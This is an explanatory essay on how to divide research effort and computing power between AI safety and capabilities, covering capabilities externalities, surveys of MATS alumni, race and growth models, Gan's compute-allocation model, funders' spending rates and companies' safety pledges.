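Safety research can advance capabilities as a by-product, and Hendrycks and Mazeika call this progress "capabilities externalities". One of their examples is work on truthfulness, which might make a model's beliefs more accurate, its confidence in them better calibrated, or its reports of them more honest. Greater accuracy is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

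Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how each method affects general capabilities as well as safety. For example, someone working on anomaly detection could check whether a method also raises accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They say researchers should improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and the more cautious should choose methods that leave capabilities almost unchanged. They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future dangers, arguing that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on now and that other people will build the stronger models anyway.

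Paul Christiano objected to this emphasis in a forum discussion. He argued that a rule against helping capabilities would discourage work on problems that actually exist. For example, companies hold back from many uses of AI because models are unreliable and confidently state falsehoods, and fixing either fault makes products more valuable. He would rather have 10 units of safety progress with 1 unit of capabilities progress than 1 unit of safety progress with none, where a unit of either takes a similar amount of labour. He proposed judging work by its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, for some exchange rate X.

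In the worked example, X is 0.06 if a unit is one researcher's labour, so Christiano's first project is worth 9.94 and his second is worth 1. Ranking the projects strictly by their ratio of safety to capabilities would favour the second, since it does nothing for capabilities. X would have to be above 9 to reverse his preference for the first project.

Christiano also guessed that if 10 per cent of researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He guessed that another 10 per cent of people in capabilities would speed it up by 3 per cent, which implies that κ is below about a third. If κ is a third, spillovers cancel only 2 per cent of the value of an average safety hire. He called his argument rough and said people should check it against the facts of each case.

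A defender of the stricter rule replied that commercial value differs from general capability. Making models more honest may help sell them without making them better at planning or reasoning. The defender also couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. Christiano thought interpretability's side effects were often far from zero, since work that reveals what a model is doing could also help people improve it.

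The defender added that if research on resisting attacks ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would move into it, and safety researchers should then work on something else. This seems to me the better argument for the rule, but it doesn't depend on acceleration being harmful. If companies would fix a fault anyway, a safety researcher who fixes it first adds less safety than she appears to, so her τ is lower whatever her κ is.

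The two sides are closer on whether to build larger models to study their dangers sooner. Christiano was much more sympathetic to avoiding this work, because the acceleration is deliberate and therefore larger. He also thought much of its apparent value comes from easy discoveries that could wait until the models exist.

### Did early safety work speed up the field?

An average κ could hide a few cases with enormous effects. One participant in the discussion with Christiano cited InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI's alignment team used people's ratings of its answers to train to follow instructions. In this participant's view, the work made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, which pushed Google to compete harder and brought billions of dollars into AI. In a broader version of the argument, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist because of efforts to build a community worried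 about AI catastrophes.

Christiano attributed much of the excitement over ChatGPT to its free public release rather than the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar system earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity. He thought safety-minded people had plausibly accelerated AI mainly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors. In his view, some of them had deliberately pursued a big advance in capabilities, so the acceleration wasn't a by-product of safety research.

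That distinction is right for estimating κ, since people who deliberately scale up models belong in n_c. It is less useful for deciding whether to fund a training programme for safety researchers, because the funder needs to know what the trainees will do later, whatever their job titles. Defenders of such programmes point out that critics who count the founding of AI companies against them should also count the people who now work on catastrophic risks because of the programmes.

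The next recruit may also have less influence on AI progress than earlier ones did. When few people took human-level AI seriously, those worried about it made up a large share of the people trying to build it, but most leading companies now take it seriously. One participant in a forum debate disagreed, arguing that people who think independently about advanced AI still do much to accelerate it, because they work out what to build next and others follow.

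In the worked example, safety work does net harm when κ exceeds about 17. Someone whose idea launches a new product line might well exceed that level. The average safety researcher almost certainly doesn't, because 1,000 people with a κ of 17 would be doing the capabilities work of 17,000, more than the whole capabilities field in the example. However, κ includes only research. The investment a product attracts also pays for chips and staff, so κ can't capture most of the harm that critics attribute to ChatGPT.

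### Where trained people end up

Training programmes can also help capabilities research, because some of their alumni may go to work on it. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78 per cent of the 72 respondents worked on alignment, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities. Only 46 per cent of the alumni replied, and those working on capabilities may have been less willing to reply. If a quarter of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all the alumni surveyed would be about 14 per cent.

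In the model, if half of all MATS alumni worked in safety at the average rate, the acceleration from those in capabilities would cancel less than 2 per cent of what the safety half added. The share would be even smaller if those in capabilities would have worked there anyway, and Kidd believes that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning without the programme.

Kidd judged in 2023 that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, partly because he thought most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered. The figure in the worked example is 17, or 50 with the lower δ.

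Later data are no more conclusive. Most of the 123 respondents to a 2025 survey of MATS alumni worked for AI safety organisations, but the survey's authors warn of a strong bias towards engaged and successful alumni. The survey also asked about employers, and AI companies employ people in both safety and capabilities. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes, but it includes only those who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn and relies on subjective judgements about who works in safety. Its author roughly estimated that 4.5 per cent worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. None of these sources measures how much the alumni achieve, so they are better evidence of whether people stay in safety than of τ.

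### When capabilities research helps safety

Capabilities research also has spillovers to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pre-training makes models more robust and easier to monitor, as well as more accurate. A better model of the world can make an AI agent less likely to cause accidents, and planning further ahead can make it more cautious about irreversible actions. Safety researchers also benefit from using stronger models as research assistants.

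The formulas above leave out these benefits, and even small ones can make a departure lower S instead of raising it. In the worked example, a departure is worth only 6 per cent of an addition, so it lowers S if each capabilities researcher does more than 6 per cent as much for safety as an average safety researcher does. With δ at 0.1, the threshold is 2 per cent.

It is hard to say whether capabilities researchers pass that threshold, because many of the improvements may only keep pace with the dangers of stronger models. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's data, more accurate image classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, but they don't count this as making a model safer than it would have been by default. A method that helps people control a model of fixed ability should count in full, while one that makes the model both more obedient and more dangerous should count for less or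 nothing.

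## How do formal models divide effort between safety and capabilities?

The earlier model of safety work before a deadline has no stopping point, because it leaves out the benefits of capabilities research. A model that includes them has a best division of effort. The simplest version is:

```
V = n_s^p × n_c^q

best split:   n_s / n_c = p / q
```

Here p and q are the elasticities of the outcome V with respect to safety and capabilities effort. If p and q are equal, 11,000 researchers do the most good with 5,500 in each field. The split in the worked example, with 1,000 in safety and 10,000 in capabilities, would be best only if q were ten times p. At the best split, moving one more researcher to safety achieves nothing, because the loss to capabilities cancels the gain to safety, but adding a researcher from outside both fields still helps.

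The published models specify what capabilities are good for. Capabilities increase consumption in growth models, help a developer beat its rivals in race models, and improve services for an AI company's customers in a recent group of models.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

In Charles Jones's 2016 growth model, a society divides its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, scientists work either on raising consumption or on building a stock of safety technology. In both, a planner weighs extra consumption against the chance of surviving to enjoy it. Li Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the planner in both models shifts resources toward safety as the society gets richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls fast enough.

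A small calculation shows why. Suppose a society that otherwise expects to survive can pay to remove a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The share of its income worth paying is roughly:

```
share of income = 0.001 × u(c) / (c × u′(c))
```

Here u(c) is the value of living with consumption c, and u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. The table compares three ways that value might rise, chosen to agree at today's income.

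| Value of living, u(c) | Share worth paying today | Share worth paying at ten times the income |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 + ln c | 0.2% | 0.43% |
| 3 − 1/c | 0.2% | 2.9% |

In the last row, people who are already rich gain almost nothing from more consumption, so giving up 3 per cent of their consumption makes little difference to them, while they would still lose everything in a catastrophe. In the first row, extra consumption remains valuable enough that the society never raises the share it spends on safety.

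If the last row is closest to the truth, successful capabilities research makes further capabilities research less worthwhile relative to safety. In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI, and he ended by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner used growth models to show in 2026 that faster development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous.

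### Why rivals choose less safety than a planner would

Race models include competition, which the planner in a growth model does not face. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, several competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A higher level makes a disaster less likely but slows development. A disaster leaves every competitor with nothing, whoever causes it. Even so, each competitor can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

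How much competitors cut safety effort depends on how much they mind losing. A competitor values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0 to the competitor, the same as a disaster.

Adding a race to the simple split shows the size of the effect. Suppose N equal laboratories divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each one's chance of winning is its share of all capabilities effort. V now depends on how the winner divided its own effort. This version is simpler than the published models:

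```
planner     safety share = p / (p + q)
N rivals    safety share = p / (p + q + e (1 − 1/N))
```

When p and q are both 1, a planner would put 50 per cent of effort into safety. Two rivals that care only about winning would each put in 40 per cent, and ten such rivals would each put in 34 per cent. If two rivals each valued the other's success half as much as their own, they would each put in 44 per cent. Rivals value speed more than the planner does because a faster rival takes some of the chance of winning from the others, which gains the planner nothing.

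If one of the two laboratories raises its safety share to 50 per cent on its own, the other's best reply is to raise its share from 40 to about 41 per cent. The more careful laboratory's chance of winning falls from 50 to 46 per cent, but the expected outcome still improves by about 2 per cent, roughly half of what an agreement between them would achieve. In this example, moving researchers to safety at one laboratory is worthwhile even though it helps a less careful competitor.

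*To regulate or not* (2019) identifies a range of risk levels at which competition leads to the wrong choice. In its early-AI case, a laboratory that skips safety work develops k times as fast but has a probability P of losing everything in a disaster. Two careful laboratories share a prize of 1. Two careless ones share k(1 − P) on average, so when P is above 1 − 1/k, everyone is better off if both laboratories are careful.

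For a single laboratory whose rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, being careful is worth 1/4, because the laboratory gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. Being careless is worth three quarters of k(1 − P), where k is how many times faster development is without safety work and P is the risk. The laboratory therefore does better by being careless until P reaches 1 − 1/(3k). If k is 1.5, laboratories are careless at any risk up to 78 per cent, although they would all be better off if all were careful at any risk above 33 per cent.

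Other race models give the competitors an explicit budget. Gan reports that Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023) let developers buy computing power and split it between safety and performance. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026) consider firms and a planner who choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety. That single choice does not determine when the safety work should happen, which matters if computing power and the danger are both growing quickly.

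### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Gan's model follows one company through a period of very fast progress, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company starts by using 50 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. The ratio of safety to capabilities is one to ten, as in the worked example, but here it is a ratio of computing power rather than people.

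If the company keeps these shares, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. A regulator chooses the shares that minimise this chance, within two limits. Customers may lose only a fixed amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months. No stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

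The model has four main equations, given here with some of Gan's symbols changed or written out in words:

```
speed of progress      = g(F) × (x K)^0.5
growth of knowledge    = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 (s / 0.05)^0.5)   per month
risk per month         = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−knowledge)
chance of catastrophe  = 1 − e^(−total risk)
```

F is the company's capability, which goes from 0 to 1, and K is its total computing power, which doubles every six months. The shares for capabilities and safety research are x and s.

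In the first equation, four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. The factor g(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. If the company halves its capabilities share, its research runs at 71 per cent of the former speed for the same model and total computing power. It finishes after 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if computing power weren't growing. For a small cut, these figures imply a delay elasticity of about 0.31, which is close to the earlier placeholder of 0.3 but applies to computing power rather than people.

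The second equation describes a stock of safety knowledge, measured in units such that each additional 0.69 halves the risk from then on. At the starting shares, half of the learning comes from studying models the company already runs, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and putting every chip into safety would make learning 2.7 times as fast as it is at 5 per cent.

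The third equation divides risk into two kinds. State risk builds up each month a capable model runs, because the model has more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. At the starting shares, each kind makes up half of the total risk, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months.

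Slower research therefore gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new AI model arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to state risk. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving computing power from capabilities to safety would raise the chance of catastrophe. That can't happen in the earlier model of safety work before a deadline, where a delay only adds time.

### Should customers or capabilities research pay?

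Taking computing power from customers for safety research resembles adding safety researchers, and taking it from capabilities research resembles moving researchers to safety. Gan compares the two after enough computing power has been taken from customers to raise the safety share to 14.8 per cent. At that point, taking another percentage point from capabilities research produces a 25 per cent larger reduction in total risk than taking it from customers. The earlier formula comparing moving with adding gives 29 per cent with these inputs, and the difference comes from the longer exposure to state risk.

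Whether to take computing power from capabilities research or from customers depends on what happens to the chips when the period ends and the company no longer needs capabilities research. If all of them can go straight to serving customers, any delay in reaching that point also delays a large increase in service. Taking a point of computing power from capabilities then harms customers 68 per cent more than taking it from them directly, but cuts risk by only 25 per cent more, so the computing power should come from customers.

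If customers can't use the freed chips, a delay only makes them wait longer for better models. Taking a point from capabilities then causes a 6 per cent smaller loss than taking one from customers and still cuts risk by 25 per cent more, so capabilities research should also give up some computing power. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5 per cent of the company's computing power after the period ends, compared with 45 per cent before it.

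This result is sensitive to the inputs. If capabilities research starts with more than 64 per cent of the computing power, it is the better source of computing power for extra safety work, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. If it starts with less than 42 per cent, it is always better to take the computing power from customers. Gan cites Anthropic's registration filing, in which at least 73 per cent of computing expenditure in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those accounts, extra safety work should come from slowing capabilities research. However, the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 per cent.

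The best source of chips for safety work also depends on how much safety work is done. Each chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last, because they have fewer left. Once customers give up more than about 30 per cent of their services during the period, taking the next chip from capabilities research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers can use every freed chip.

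How quickly the value people place on AI services rises with quantity can also reverse the answer. Gan assumes it rises with the square root of quantity. If it rises with the fourth root, customers lose more from each cut in services, so the resources for safety should come from capabilities research. If it rises with the three-quarter power, the resources should come from customer services, even when customers can't use the freed chips.

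### Why safety comes early

Timing makes a large difference even when customers pay for everything and no capability is delayed. The table shows the best rules among those that give up 11.5 per cent of services.

| Rule | Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shares throughout | 5% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change of shares | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
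| Up to eleven changes | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

The rule that changes the safety share once keeps it high for about 12 months, until capability reaches 0.3. By month 16, when much of the danger is still to come, this rule has added about 0.66 units of knowledge beyond what the starting shares would have produced, compared with about 0.49 for the constant rule. For the same loss of service, the one-change rule cuts the remaining risk by 48 per cent and the constant rule cuts it by 39 per cent.

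The early rule can devote a larger share of computing power to safety because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at the start, so customers lose less service for each percentage point diverted. Knowledge gained early can also reduce more of the danger, most of which has passed by the last month.

Letting the regulator also slow capabilities research adds little at this cost. The risk falls by another 0.9 percentage points if customers can't use the freed chips, and hardly at all if they can. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, early safety work at customers' expense lowers it to 14 per cent.

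In the growth models, safety's share rises as society gets richer, whereas in Gan's model it falls relative to the customers' share. Gan gives three reasons for the difference. First, the regulator values services equally at every date, however plentiful they are. Second, the danger stops when the period ends. Third, learning depends on the share of chips used for safety research, not their number, so waiting for more chips doesn't help safety. If the part of learning that uses chips grew with the square root of their number, the third reason would no longer hold.

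The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies, describes a different way of using extra time. It argues that slowing down is more valuable late in the period, because the risk is higher then and more capable AI systems can help with alignment. Gan's main model leaves out this help from AI systems because it keeps the productivity of safety research constant.

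*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models when to pause capabilities research for 12 months and give its chips to safety. With constant productivity, the best time to pause is at the start, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If productivity triples over the period and early knowledge loses half its value by the end, the best time is month 9. Pausing then leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at the start. The advantage of waiting would presumably be clearer if later models were assumed to help more.

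### Guarantees that depend on an unmeasured number

The companion paper examines whether a regulator can promise both that monthly risk never exceeds a fixed ceiling and that no capability arrives more than a year late. The ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 per cent in total.

Without any safety knowledge, the state risk from the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times (log₂ 57 is about 5.8). If the company puts every chip into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, counting the 18-month period and the permitted delay.

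If safety research were only 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the job would take the full 30 months even if every chip were used for safety research, leaving none for capabilities research. If it were any less productive, no rule could meet both guarantees.

Gan then gives a plan that needs productivity of at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. The company spends a year only on safety research, then does its original capabilities research a year late. By then its total number of chips has quadrupled, so the capabilities research uses an eighth of them instead of half, and the rest stay in safety research. Nobody knows whether another plan would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 per cent.

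Under the plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the service they would have received over five years. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. A less drastic version, which returns safety research to 5 per cent of the chips after the first year, fulfils the promises only if productivity is at least 8 per cent higher than Gan assumes.

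As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from figures that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example" after about a week's work on its proposals. They include the 75 per cent risk at full speed and a risk of about 40 per cent if outside assessors held companies to a limit. Gan treats the lower figure as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk that far. The 18 months and the year that a rival would need to catch up are also AI Futures Project judgements, while the starting shares are Gan's own assumption.

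The fall from 75 to 51 per cent therefore follows from one group's guesses and is not evidence that they are right. The productivity value that matches those guesses could easily be wrong by more than the gap between 57 and 100 per cent. At half the assumed productivity, a regulator couldn't make the joint promise at all.

Both papers are working papers, and neither mentions peer review. Gan used Anthropic's model Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and reports checking all the output. The central calculations, including those for the 22.1 months, the 57 per cent and the learning rates, are easy to reproduce by hand. The best rules that change the shares many times come from numerical searches, and Gan describes them as the best candidates found, not as proven optima.

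### When should funders spend their money?

Philanthropists who fund safety research must also choose between spending early and waiting. A model on the Effective Altruism Forum, with projections starting in 2022, treats them as one funder who can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, or save and earn interest. Spending has diminishing returns within each year. The chance of success when advanced AI arrives is an S-shaped function of the stocks of research and influence, and the funder tries to maximise that chance over all possible arrival dates.

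One paper concluded from a formal model that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and up to 35 per cent if safety is hard and AI is likely to arrive around 2030. If safety is hard but AI is likely to arrive around 2050, the best rate for the rest of the 2020s is about 6.5 per cent. The paper estimated that the actual rate was at most 3 per cent. These results depend on inputs that the paper called guesses.

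A commenter who had built his own model of when to donate thought that this one was broadly on the right track but had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One mistake involved a possible "fire alarm", a late warning after which the funder would spend all its remaining money. The relative value of spending before and after the warning seemed to depend on whether the model counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars.

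An error like this can occur when two kinds of spending have different exponents. Suppose the benefit of spending m is m^0.3 before the warning and m^0.5 after it. If m is in millions, a billion dollars is worth about 8 before the warning and 32 after it, so waiting looks four times as good. If m is in billions, both values are 1 and waiting looks no better. A correct model needs a constant in each formula that changes with the unit.

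One author replied that he didn't expect this problem to affect the main results, because they assumed no spending after the warning. He planned to use the same exponent for both periods, with a multiplier to make late spending more or less effective. That would remove the dependence on the unit. He acknowledged that he hadn't yet worked through the commenter's other points.

The commenter also questioned the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the money has to predict how other funders and AI companies will respond, which makes the problem game-theoretic. Another reader thought that spending much faster would do harm, for example by giving the funders a reputation for waste, or because the funders were already paying for every good project they could find. The model has an unlimited supply of projects of slowly falling quality, so it can't represent either worry.

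### Pledges and minimum shares

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed amount in July 2023. Gan describes it as 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years for aligning superintelligence. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team meant to do this work, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

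OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent was a share of a fixed stock of computing power, so it is not directly comparable with the 14.8 per cent in Gan's constant rule. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every six months, the rate assumed in the model, the pledge would have amounted to 5 per cent of the total after one year and little more than 1 per cent after two. Safety's share would have fallen over time, as it does in Gan's best rules, but most of the decline would have come well before the period those rules cover.

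The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of computing power that would rise as a company grew. At least 70 per cent would serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent would go to safety research, leaving no more than 5 per cent for capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent and rise once regulators learned to enforce it. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so they would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research.

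These shares would slow progress far more than any rule in the table above. With 5 per cent of the chips in capabilities research, Gan's speed equation gives a period of 33 months instead of 18, which breaks the 12-month limit. But the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5 per cent of the chips into capabilities research. The period would then last about 28 months, and a rough calculation with Gan's other equations puts the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent. Because of the delay, customers would lose far more than the 11.5 per cent of services that Gan allows in the main case.

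The companion paper tests similar minimums, with 25 per cent of computing power in safety and 7.7 per cent in capabilities. If the safety work produces no knowledge, the slower pace raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models run for longer.

Other proposals fall between these figures. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Gan's 55 per cent for research would be about 18 per cent of all computing power, a little above the share under the constant rule. Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires internal controls and outside audits but sets no minimum for safety research.
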